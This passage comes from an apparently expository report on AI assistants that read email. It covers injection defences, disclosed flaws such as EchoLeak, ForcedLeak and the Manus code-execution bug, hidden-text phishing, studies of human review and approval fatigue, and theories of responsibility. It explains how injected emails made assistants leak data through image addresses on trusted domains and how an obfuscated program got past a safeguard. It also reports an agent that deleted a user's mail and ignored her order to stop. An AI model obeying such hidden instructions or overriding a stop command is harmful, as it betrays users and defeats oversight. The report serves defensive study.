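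Zhang and colleagues propose asking whether the source of a statement has the authority to decide the matter. A buyer can say why she wants a refund, but the platform's record determines how much she gets. Systems could therefore take each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. A bank, for example, could take the payment amount from its own records and the date of receipt from its mail server, rather than from the text of an email.

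But the message itself is the best source for some facts. Only the customer can say that she did not make the payment. If the second model omits her denial or mislabels her email, the bank has no other record that would reveal the mistake.

Defences that make a model ignore instructions in a message can cause the same kind of loss without an attacker. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a test that distinguishes a model that ignores an inserted instruction from one that faithfully processes it as text, for example by translating it. Across 1,168 examples and 48 configurations, no model or defence did well at both resisting instructions and preserving text. The model that preserved text best scored 96.5% for fidelity but only 47.8% for security. The most secure defences reached 99.3% for security but only 71.0% to 73.9% for fidelity.

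A defence that suppresses anything resembling an instruction might produce a summary that omits a customer's request for her money. An evaluation that counts only successful attacks would not record the omission as an error.

Security policies also forbid actions, but the main risk to a customer with a deadline is that the assistant fails to act. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with requirements for the whole plan, such as that every open ticket must eventually be closed. Their software checks the plan before any step runs and can send it back for repair. A bank could use this to reject a plan that identifies a dispute but never opens a case. The check would not help if the second model failed to identify the dispute.

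### Simpler limits

Many deployers will not build a system with two models and a custom interpreter, but they can remove permissions. Read-only access stops an assistant from sending or deleting anything or making payments. The closest equivalent that has been tested is Tool Filter, which has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any data, then disables the rest. For a request to summarise mail, only reading tools should remain. In Costa and colleagues' tests, Tool Filter reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20 overall, and from 33 to 4 on email, calendar and file tasks.

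This works when the attacker needs a tool that the user's task does not require. It would not stop the false refund, because the assistant needs the refund tool to settle the dispute.

A fixed list of recipients prevents an assistant from sending private mail to an unknown address. It does not stop messages to staff, and Beurer-Kellner et al. point out that an attacker may want the assistant to ask an employee to approve a sensitive action. A fixed list also prevents replies to new customers. If the bank makes an exception for whoever sent the email, an attacker becomes a permitted recipient by writing in.

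Blocking outgoing links stops a manipulated assistant from leaking private data through web addresses. The assistant can put the data into an address, and the data reaches the attacker's server when somebody clicks the link or a program automatically loads an image from that address. Meta suggests that an agent should open only addresses from trusted sources, and none that it has composed itself. Data can also leave in an ordinary reply, for instance as invisible characters, so blocking links works best together with control over recipients.

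Neither Costa and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested fixed recipients or link blocking separately, so their results do not show how much either limit contributes. A deployer could measure this on a test copy of its own system by running the same attacks and the same ordinary requests with each limit on and off. The ordinary requests should include mail from new customers and mail with necessary links, which the limits are most likely to disrupt.

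## Disclosed vulnerabilities and attacks found in use

Security researchers who find a flaw in a commercial product usually report it privately to the supplier and publish the details once the supplier has fixed it. Since 2025, several of these disclosures have described AI assistants that an outsider could manipulate by sending a message. They show that an attack worked on a product organisations were using, rather than on a simulated assistant. Companies that filter email have also started to find messages in circulation that contain hidden text meant for AI systems.

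The table compares four of the disclosed flaws. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with sales and customer records. Manus is a general-purpose agent that users can connect to Gmail and other services.

| Flaw | What the sender had to do | What the user had to do | What the assistant could reach | Fix |
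|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Copilot) | Send an email | Use Copilot as usual | The user's mail and other company data | May 2025 |
| ForcedLeak (Agentforce) | Fill in a public web form | Ask the agent about the entry | Customer and sales records | September 2025 |
| False warnings in summaries (Copilot) | Send an email | Ask for a summary, then click a link | The email and, in some tests, recent chat messages | March 2026 |
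| Code execution (Manus) | Send an email | Have Manus read the email | The computer Manus works on and any connected services | By October 2026 |

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finalised its fix in May and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

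An attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. When she later asks Copilot a question, it searches her mail and files for relevant material, retrieves the attacker's email and follows the instructions. It gathers sensitive information and sends it out through the web address of an image that her software loads automatically. Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because she never has to open the email or click on anything.

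*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, explains how it got past Microsoft's defences against several of these steps. A prompt-injection classifier failed to flag the email, and Copilot's link remover missed the image address because of how it was written. Copilot also blocked images from unknown domains, but such a block gives little protection if an approved address forwards requests to anywhere on the internet. The researchers routed the request through an approved Microsoft Teams address, and a Microsoft service then fetched the image from the attacker's server and passed on the stolen data.

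Similar attacks preceded EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, in which a malicious email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked it. According to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the use of images to carry data out goes back to 2023, and many suppliers have had to fix flaws that allowed it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, considers EchoLeak an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He expects the problem wherever a system combines three properties that roughly match those in Meta's Rule of Two.

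SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw against customers and that customers did not need to take any action. Because Microsoft runs the service, it is better placed than its customers to know whether anyone had exploited the flaw, but outsiders cannot check this.

### ForcedLeak

In ForcedLeak, the malicious message arrived through Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, which lets a company publish a web form for potential customers and saves their answers in its customer database. Martin (2025) describes in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* how the security company Noma wrote instructions into the form's description field, which accepts long text. The instructions took effect only when an employee asked the agent about that entry. The agent did what the employee asked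 but also followed the hidden instructions, which told it to collect data from other records and send it out in a request for an image.

Salesforce allowed such requests only to trusted domains, but one domain on its list had expired and was for sale. An attacker who bought it would have received the data at an address Salesforce's software still trusted. SecurityWeek therefore judged, in *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, that an attack had a good chance of going undetected.

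Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce regained control of the domain and, on 8 September, began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents. These measures stop data from leaving by this route, but they would not by themselves stop a form entry from changing what the agent tells an employee. Noma said that any organisation using Agentforce with the web form could have been affected. Salesforce mentioned no victims in its statement.

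A form entry can stay in a database for months before somebody asks about it, so Noma also advised customers to search their existing entries for suspicious text. Entries submitted through web forms also bypass the email checks described earlier. If the bank in the invented example offered a complaints form and let an agent read the entries, neither DMARC nor the bank's spam filter would examine those entries.

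### False warnings in Copilot's summaries

In January 2026, Andi Ahmeti of the security company Permiso reported to Microsoft that an email could make Copilot add a false security warning to its summary. The attacker puts instructions at the end of an otherwise normal email and formats them so the reader is unlikely to see them. An employee who asks for a summary gets an accurate one, followed by a notice that somebody has signed in to her account and a link to "secure" it.

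Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three places where employees can ask for a summary. Outlook's "Summarize" button did not process a blatant instruction, but its behaviour was less predictable when the email was longer and more natural. The Copilot chat panel in Outlook was usually more resistant, though it followed the hidden text in some email programs. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to add the attacker's text to the summary. A deployer that tested only the Outlook button with a crude attack would therefore have overestimated its protection. Permiso does not give the number of attempts, so success rates cannot be calculated for any of the three.

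In some tests, Copilot also looked up the employee's recent Teams messages and put their content into the link. If she clicked the link, the attacker could receive that content. Permiso observed the search and the link but does not claim that theft would always follow, because that also depends on the employee's permissions and the organisation's other security controls.

Microsoft reproduced the problem within five days and completed its fix on 11 March. The vulnerability record, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026), rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10 and says a user has to take part for the attack to work. When the record was updated in May, it still listed no fixed version. This may be because Microsoft can change an online service without releasing a new version. A deployer that relied on the record alone would think the flaw was still open.

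Underhill (2026) reports in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* that Permiso's researchers said their findings did not indicate widespread exploitation. Ahmeti told Underhill that the warning became much more convincing inside Copilot's panel, because people have learned to distrust emails but not AI summaries. This is plausible, but Permiso does not describe testing it on employees.

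### Manus and the late warning

Manus can run programs on a virtual computer in the cloud. Adversa AI's *Manus Agent Security Risks* lists Gmail, Google Drive, the payment service Stripe and the software site GitHub among the services Manus can connect to. In October 2026, researchers at Salt Labs reported that they had used an email to make Manus run code.

TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Salt Labs first sent an email with a hidden instruction to a Gmail account connected to Manus. The agent started to follow the instruction, but a safeguard flagged the action as dangerous, interrupted it and warned the user. The researchers concluded that Manus had treated the email as a command and that only the safeguard had stopped it.

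They then looked for an instruction that the safeguard would not recognise in time. After several attempts, they wrote a small, harmless program in an obscure notation. Manus ran the program, apparently while trying to decode the text, and warned the user about the email only afterwards.

A late warning can help the user limit the damage, for example by disconnecting an account, but it cannot reverse a payment or recover a leaked file. It may also mislead her, because in the first test the same kind of warning meant that Manus had stopped the attack, and she could reasonably assume it had done so again.

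In the demonstration, Salt Labs ran only one basic command. TechRadar does not report that Salt Labs read private mail or that anyone else had used the method. According to Adversa AI, Manus gives each task its own isolated machine. This should contain some of the harm, but it does not protect data in the services the user has connected.

Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such reports, and says the flaw can no longer be exploited. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes a different flaw, which its author had reported a year earlier, in June 2025, through customer support, the only channel he could find.

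### How far to trust the disclosures

There is little reason to doubt that these flaws existed, even though Noma, Permiso and Aim Security sell protection for AI systems or company accounts and so benefit when customers worry about such flaws. Microsoft and Salesforce had no obvious reason to confirm embarrassing flaws that did not exist, yet Microsoft reproduced Permiso's attack and both companies changed their products in response to the reports.

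Claims about how serious a flaw is deserve more caution. Varonis (2025), another security company, called ForcedLeak "actively exploitable" on 30 October, more than seven weeks after Salesforce started enforcing its list of trusted addresses. In 2026 Varonis found a flaw in Copilot, SearchLeak, which let an attacker steal emails and files if the user clicked a link. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Varonis called the flaw critical, while Microsoft rated it medium, at 6.5 out of 10, partly because the user had to click.

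*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3, but the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also lists 9.3 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), but it is probably repeating Microsoft's figure. These scores describe how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much harm could follow, so an organisation cannot use them to estimate how many attacks have taken place.

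The public record also omits some flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies paid researchers for finding vulnerabilities in AI agents that work with GitHub, but issued neither catalogue numbers nor public warnings. Customers still using an old version may never learn that it is vulnerable, because scanners for known flaws rely on those numbers. Counts of published vulnerabilities therefore understate how many researchers have found, and they do not measure attacks by criminals.

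### Hidden text in real phishing emails

Evidence of criminal use comes mainly from companies that filter email. They have found two kinds of hidden text, which journalists sometimes treat as the same thing.

Some attacks hide a large amount of harmless text, instead of instructions, in a phishing email (one that tries to trick someone into giving up a password or money) so that a filter will classify the whole message as harmless. This is the "good word" attack that Lowd and Meek tested in 2005, now aimed partly at language models. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes emails that Sublime Security found in 2026, one of which hid an entire romance novel. Sublime's engineer had seen a few dozen cases in a week but said, "We did not see it work."

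In July 2026 the email security company Barracuda reported more than a million phishing emails with hidden harmless text, according to Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026). This figure counts the attempts Barracuda identified and does not measure how many got past a filter or deceived anyone. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, nevertheless records the campaign as having caused harm. The entry's AI-generated summary is based on Barracuda's findings, so it is not independent confirmation.

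The other kind of hidden text is prompt injection. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) described a possible early case, in which a false notice about an expiring password contained hidden text that seemed designed to confuse automated security tools. Daniel Rapp of the email security company Proofpoint later told IEEE Spectrum about emails that contain two versions of the message. The recipient's email program displays one, and the other contains instructions that an AI system may read.

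On 7 October 2026, Barracuda gave the clearest account of a campaign that targeted both employees and their AI assistants. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that rely on the sender's reputation. It had a password-protected attachment, with the password in the text. Security software has difficulty inspecting such a file, but an employee can open it and expose herself to malware or password theft.

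If the employee overlooked the email, the hidden instructions might cause her assistant to describe it in a summary as legitimate or urgent, and she might then go back and open it. The attack can work even if the assistant only sorts or summarises mail.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to list changing the supplier's bank details as a task in its summary. An employee who made the change would send the next payment to the attacker. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Infosecurity Magazine's account does not name any organisation that lost money or data.

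### How many victims there are

Addison (2026) gives the most direct estimate in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*, an article for the security company Darktrace. She wrote in May 2026 that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims. Her estimate is fairly credible because Darktrace sells email protection and would gain from a higher number. She does not name the victims or describe what they lost.

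Addison also reports a 90% rise since late 2025 in the number of Darktrace customers whose systems showed signs of possible attempts. He gives no starting number, so the rise could be from 10 customers to 19 or from 1,000 to 1,900. Darktrace could not always establish that a suspicious email was an attack, and some of the increase may come from harmless emails containing text that resembles instructions. The figure suggests that attackers are experimenting, but it does not measure their success.

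Chadha's *Your email knows where your money is* describes a simulation by Barracuda in which an attacker diverted $247,500 with Copilot's help, so the sum was not a real loss. The attacker began with control of an employee's account and used Copilot to search her company's mail, so the case did not involve an outsider manipulating an assistant by email.

Figures for ordinary email fraud are far larger. Microsoft (2026) describes a single campaign of fraudulent business emails that reached more than 67,000 users in 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Barracuda examined 3.1 billion emails from January 2026 and found that one in three was malicious, spam or otherwise unwanted (Tarre, 2026, *AI fuels rise in phishing attacks, Barracuda finds*). Criminals who can still deceive people directly have less reason to develop attacks on people's AI assistants. That may change as more organisations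 let assistants read mail and act on it.

There are also likely to be more victims than have been confirmed, because some of these attacks leave little evidence for the victim to find. In September 2025, researchers disclosed ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. An email with hidden text could make the agent search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or in their employer's security records. OpenAI has fixed the flaw. In EchoLeak, the data would have left through a Microsoft address, which an administrator would have little reason to question.

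Manipulated summaries are even harder to trace. Suppose hidden text in an email causes an AI assistant to list a false invoice as urgent, and an employee pays it as a result. Her company will probably discover the loss and record it as invoice fraud. Investigators will find the hidden text only if they ask what the assistant told her and examine the email's underlying code. If the summary was not saved, they may not be able to tell whether it influenced her.

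Providers could find some of these cases by searching their own records for known attacks, as Microsoft may have done before it said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak. But these searches would miss methods the provider doesn't know about, and a provider cannot easily tell whether a misleading summary led someone to make a payment.

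## Studies of people who check AI sorting and drafting

Organisations often try to control these errors by having an employee check the AI system's output. The best evidence on how well these checks work comes from medicine. Patients write to their doctors through online portals, a language model drafts a reply, and a doctor edits and sends it. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes.

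### Planted errors in replies to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages in a simulation. Four drafts contained a serious error. One got the name of a medicine wrong and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth responded to a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as if it were a stomach bug.

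The PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports on 20 doctors who checked AI drafts containing four errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and the average doctor missed about two thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use.

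Editing a draft is poor evidence that a doctor checked it thoroughly. For each faulty draft, at most nine doctors sent it unedited but at least 13 left its error in place, so at least four edited the text and still missed the error. A hospital that counted every edited draft as checked would overestimate how many errors its doctors catch.

A sample of twenty doctors is too small to give a precise rate, and doctors may take more care with their own patients. All twenty worked from drafts, so the experiment does not show how many would have overlooked the blood clot if they had written the reply themselves.

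In an earlier study, *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) gave six cancer specialists replies that GPT-4 had drafted to 100 invented patient messages. In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), they judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong about how urgent the situation was or failed to convey it.

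If doctors missed two thirds of such drafts, as in Biro's experiment, about 47 of every 1,000 replies would still carry a risk of severe harm. This estimate is rough because the two studies involved different errors and Chen and colleagues collected opinions about invented cases. Their study also dates from 2023, and current models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### Drafts in daily use

Outside an experiment, doctors can ignore a draft and write their own reply. In a pilot by Garcia and colleagues, described in Physician's Weekly, 162 clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average, with no change in the time they spent reading or replying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, also found low use and inconsistent time savings. Clinicians had to edit nearly every draft before sending it.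 Low use limits how many faulty drafts reach patients, but it does not show that doctors choose the right drafts to use.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, for which researchers built a tool that compares AI drafts with real replies. They concluded that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than they would need to write the reply. A doctor who uses drafts to save time therefore has a reason to check them quickly.

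The way a doctor edits also affects the result. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some replies from scratch, edited some of the model's drafts directly, and told the model what to change in others. Giving instructions took less effort but introduced errors, so a doctor who works this way has to check the revised draft again.

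An AI-drafted reply may tell a patient that someone reviewed it even if no one did. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* includes an example of an AI draft that already ended with a sentence saying that a named employee had reviewed and edited it. The doctor did rewrite this draft, cutting it from 103 words to 59. But if the doctor had sent it unread, the patient would have received the same sentence, unless the software removed it.

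### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it. It can lead people to act on wrong advice or to do nothing because the system gave no warning.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

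These falls overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions helped radiologists reach the higher figures. The experiment did not measure their performance without suggestions. Still, experience protected them only partly, even though the system was wrong in nearly a third of the later cases.

Chen and colleagues found signs of the same tendency in written replies. The specialists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were also closer in content to the unedited drafts than to the specialists' own replies. Agreement between specialists rose from 0.10 for their own replies to 0.52 for the edited drafts, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

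This could mean that the drafts made good care more consistent, or that the specialists adopted the model's assessment instead of their own. The drafts contained more general education than the specialists' replies but were less likely to tell the patient to come in. A doctor who improved the wording of such a draft could easily send a longer, friendlier reply that left out the most important advice, which was to come in.

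Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. Biro and colleagues suggested that the doctors' attention may have declined because most of the drafts were fine. If so, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. For example, if a model produces 100 faulty drafts in 1,000 and an employee catches a third of them, 67 reach customers. If a better model produces only ten, the employee, who now rarely sees an error, might catch one. Only nine faulty replies then reach customers, but almost all of the improvement comes from the model. The organisation would be wrong to rely on the employee to catch the errors that remain.

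### Approval requests from agents

An agent that asks permission before each action gives its user many small decisions to make. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The largest measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% were harmful, so this figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

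In an experiment by Anthropic, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%). They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6%.

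Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. They caught fewer commands as the session went on, which low stakes alone would not explain. The decline is consistent with fatigue, although testers who received 50 requests may have differed from those who received a few.

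Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied tasks closer to those of an office assistant. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately let through about 40% of those seven actions.

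Another group first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then received fewer requests (10.9 on average, instead of 18) but let through about 60% of the unwanted actions, nearly always by approving them when asked. The groups' systems differed in several ways, so the study cannot establish why, but receiving fewer requests did not make people more careful.

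Yan's participants still blocked a much larger share of bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. Seven of the 18 requests they saw were for bad actions, whereas each tester saw one among many harmless requests. The requests in Yan's study also described what the agent was about to do. In most products, the user sees only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

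Poor approval requests can lead people to stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. A few reports involved both problems.

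Even an attentive user may not be able to stop an agent by refusing a request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to look for another way to finish the task. Software also has to enforce the approval step. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

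### What the reviewer never sees

The doctors in Biro's experiment could read each patient's message as well as the draft, so they could have noticed what the draft left out, but Medical Economics reports that only five of the 20 flagged the missed ketoacidosis. *For the record*, a review of AI-written medical notes, explains that omissions are hard to find because the reviewer must recognise that something is absent. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) adds that busy clinicians would have to apply a checklist of their own as well as answer the message.

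An employee who sees only the AI system's output is even less likely to catch an error. If a summary leaves out the bank customer's denial, nothing in it looks wrong, so the employee has no reason to open the original email.

If the spam filter has blocked the complaint, there is no summary or draft to check, so an employee could correct every error in every draft and still not find it. The share of drafts that employees correct does not measure this problem, and might even fall when a filter blocks more of the unusual messages, since those are the most likely to produce a bad draft.

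Employees can eventually see every message in a ranked queue, but the ranking determines when. Suppose 150 messages are ahead of the customer's complaint, the employee answers 50 a day, and 40 new messages with a higher priority arrive each day. The complaint moves up ten places a day and reaches the top after 15 working days. The employee may recognise it at once as a payment dispute, but the bank could already have missed the deadline. Case managers at the Department for Work and Pensions, who read every journal message, can likewise reach an urgent one late.

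### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for it.

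Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopted the system.

The experiments with doctors, radiologists and software testers support his claim about what people can do, but they do not test his claim that oversight policies encourage agencies to adopt bad systems. Testing that would require evidence about how agencies decide which systems to adopt.

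The best reply to Green is that people do catch errors when they can check the system's answer against independent information. A 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which Green acknowledges, examined staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline. A technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores, and the staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They knew what the caller had alleged, so they did not depend on the score alone.

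*For the record* reports an even larger benefit in medical dictation, where human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer can compare such a note with the recording or with her own memory of what she said. An employee who checks an email summary can make a similar comparison only if she reads the original email, which takes much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

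Green also accepts that "cognitive forcing" can reduce overreliance on a system. One version requires reviewers to decide for themselves before they see the system's decision. At the bank, an employee would read the customer's email and decide whether it was a payment dispute before the software displayed its label. This takes time, so a bank might reserve it for messages where a mistake would be expensive.

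People may pay more attention when they are asked about larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans, but it does not show that they notice dangerous steps, since they may simply prefer a different approach.

A second AI system could also check the drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* tested a checker that compares each draft with clinicians' replies to similar messages. These replies helped it identify errors, but it also flagged slightly more drafts as too short or lacking in empathy. The study did not establish whether doctors catch more errors when they see the checker's warnings, and many minor warnings could add to their fatigue.

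According to an analysis published by the European Corporate Governance Institute, most oversight rules treat the algorithm as if no person took part in the decision. Testing the algorithm alone cannot show whether the reviewer corrects its errors or adds new ones. A bank could test both together by sending itself realistic complaints from outside addresses and counting how many its employees handle correctly before the deadline. This would also catch complaints that the filter blocked or the classifier ranked too low, which a check of finished drafts would miss.

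## Arguments about who is responsible

When an AI intermediary mishandles a message and somebody is hurt, each party can often blame another. In an invented example, a tenant emails her landlord, a housing association: "The socket by the sink is sparking again. The electrician was supposed to come last week." The landlord sorts its mail with a purchased tool, which runs on another company's language model. The tool treats her email as an update on an existing job and labels it "no reply needed", much like the Foreign Office's "No Response Required". On Friday afternoon a clerk archives all 400 messages with that label at once. On Tuesday the tenant gets an electric shock from the socket and goes to hospital.

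| Party | What it knew | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Tenants report dangerous faults by email, and the tool sometimes makes mistakes | The choice of tool, its threshold, the clerk's instructions and her workload |
| Clerk | The label is usually right; she had not read this email | Whether to open messages before archiving them |
| Tool supplier | How the tool performs for its customers in general | The labels, the default threshold and the warnings to customers |
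| Model supplier | How the model performs on general tests, but nothing about repairs | The model, and when to replace it |

### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this difficulty "the problem of many hands". He was writing about governments, in which many officials contribute to each decision. The argument, which Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, extends to large organisations generally, runs roughly as follows:

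1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome to the extent that her act or omission helped to cause it, and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.
2. In a large organisation, many people each contribute a little to an outcome.
3. Many of them therefore have an excuse, or deserve blame for only a small part of it.
4. The blame that individuals deserve can then add up to less than the harm.

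The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) list it as one of her four barriers to accountability. The others are treating software errors as unavoidable, using the computer as a scapegoat, and letting software companies own a product without being liable for it. All four could appear in the tenant's case. The landlord says the tool supplier built the tool, the tool supplier says every classifier makes mistakes, the clerk says the system marked the message as needing no reply, and the model supplier's terms disclaim responsibility for what customers do with the model.

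Thompson does not accept that everybody is excused when many people are involved. He rejects the plea that "someone else would have done it" because, if it excused one person, it would excuse each of the others too, and nobody would be responsible. It is therefore no excuse for the clerk that any colleague would have cleared the queue, or for the tool supplier that the landlord would have bought a rival product.

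Thompson also loosens the strict test of causation, counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient cause been present. Suppose the landlord was so short of electricians that nobody would have reached the tenant by Tuesday even if the clerk had read her email. The wrong label kept the email from the repairs team, but the shortage would have delayed the repair anyway. On the strict test, neither caused the injury, because removing only one would not have prevented it. On Thompson's test, both did.

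Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. A manager can be responsible for a mistake she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Although the landlord could not have known that the tool would misread this email, it could have known that a tool sorting repair mail will sometimes misread an urgent request, and that nobody would notice if the clerk archived the messages unread.

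Thompson recommends describing the outcome precisely. It is hard to single out anyone as the cause of "the tenant's injury", but "nobody read messages with this label before archiving them" describes a procedure that some manager approved. Braham and van Hees draw a related distinction between a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, and fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility in the tenant's case looks fragmented. The landlord is responsible for the procedure, the clerk for any care she could have taken but did not, and the tool supplier for a label that covered both finished business and reports of faults.

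### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, makes a stronger claim, that with some machines nobody can justly take the blame. His argument has five steps:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible only if she had enough control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that does not.
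3. A machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour in response to its surroundings, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the work, so it has to face the gap.

One of his examples is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own program since leaving the factory.

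The third step fits the tenant's case only loosely, because many purchased tools do not learn from the messages they sort. Their behaviour may change when a supplier replaces the model, but between replacements the landlord can test the tool on old mail. The landlord still cannot predict the label on every future email, so some of the unpredictability remains.

The main objection is that the landlord chose the tool and its threshold, and that knowing how often it would fail is enough to make the landlord responsible. Suppose a test on last year's mail shows that the tool puts 2% of urgent repair requests under "no reply needed". With 500 urgent requests a year, the landlord should expect about ten of these errors. It can predict that some tenants will wait for a repair that nobody has ordered, even though it cannot predict which ones.

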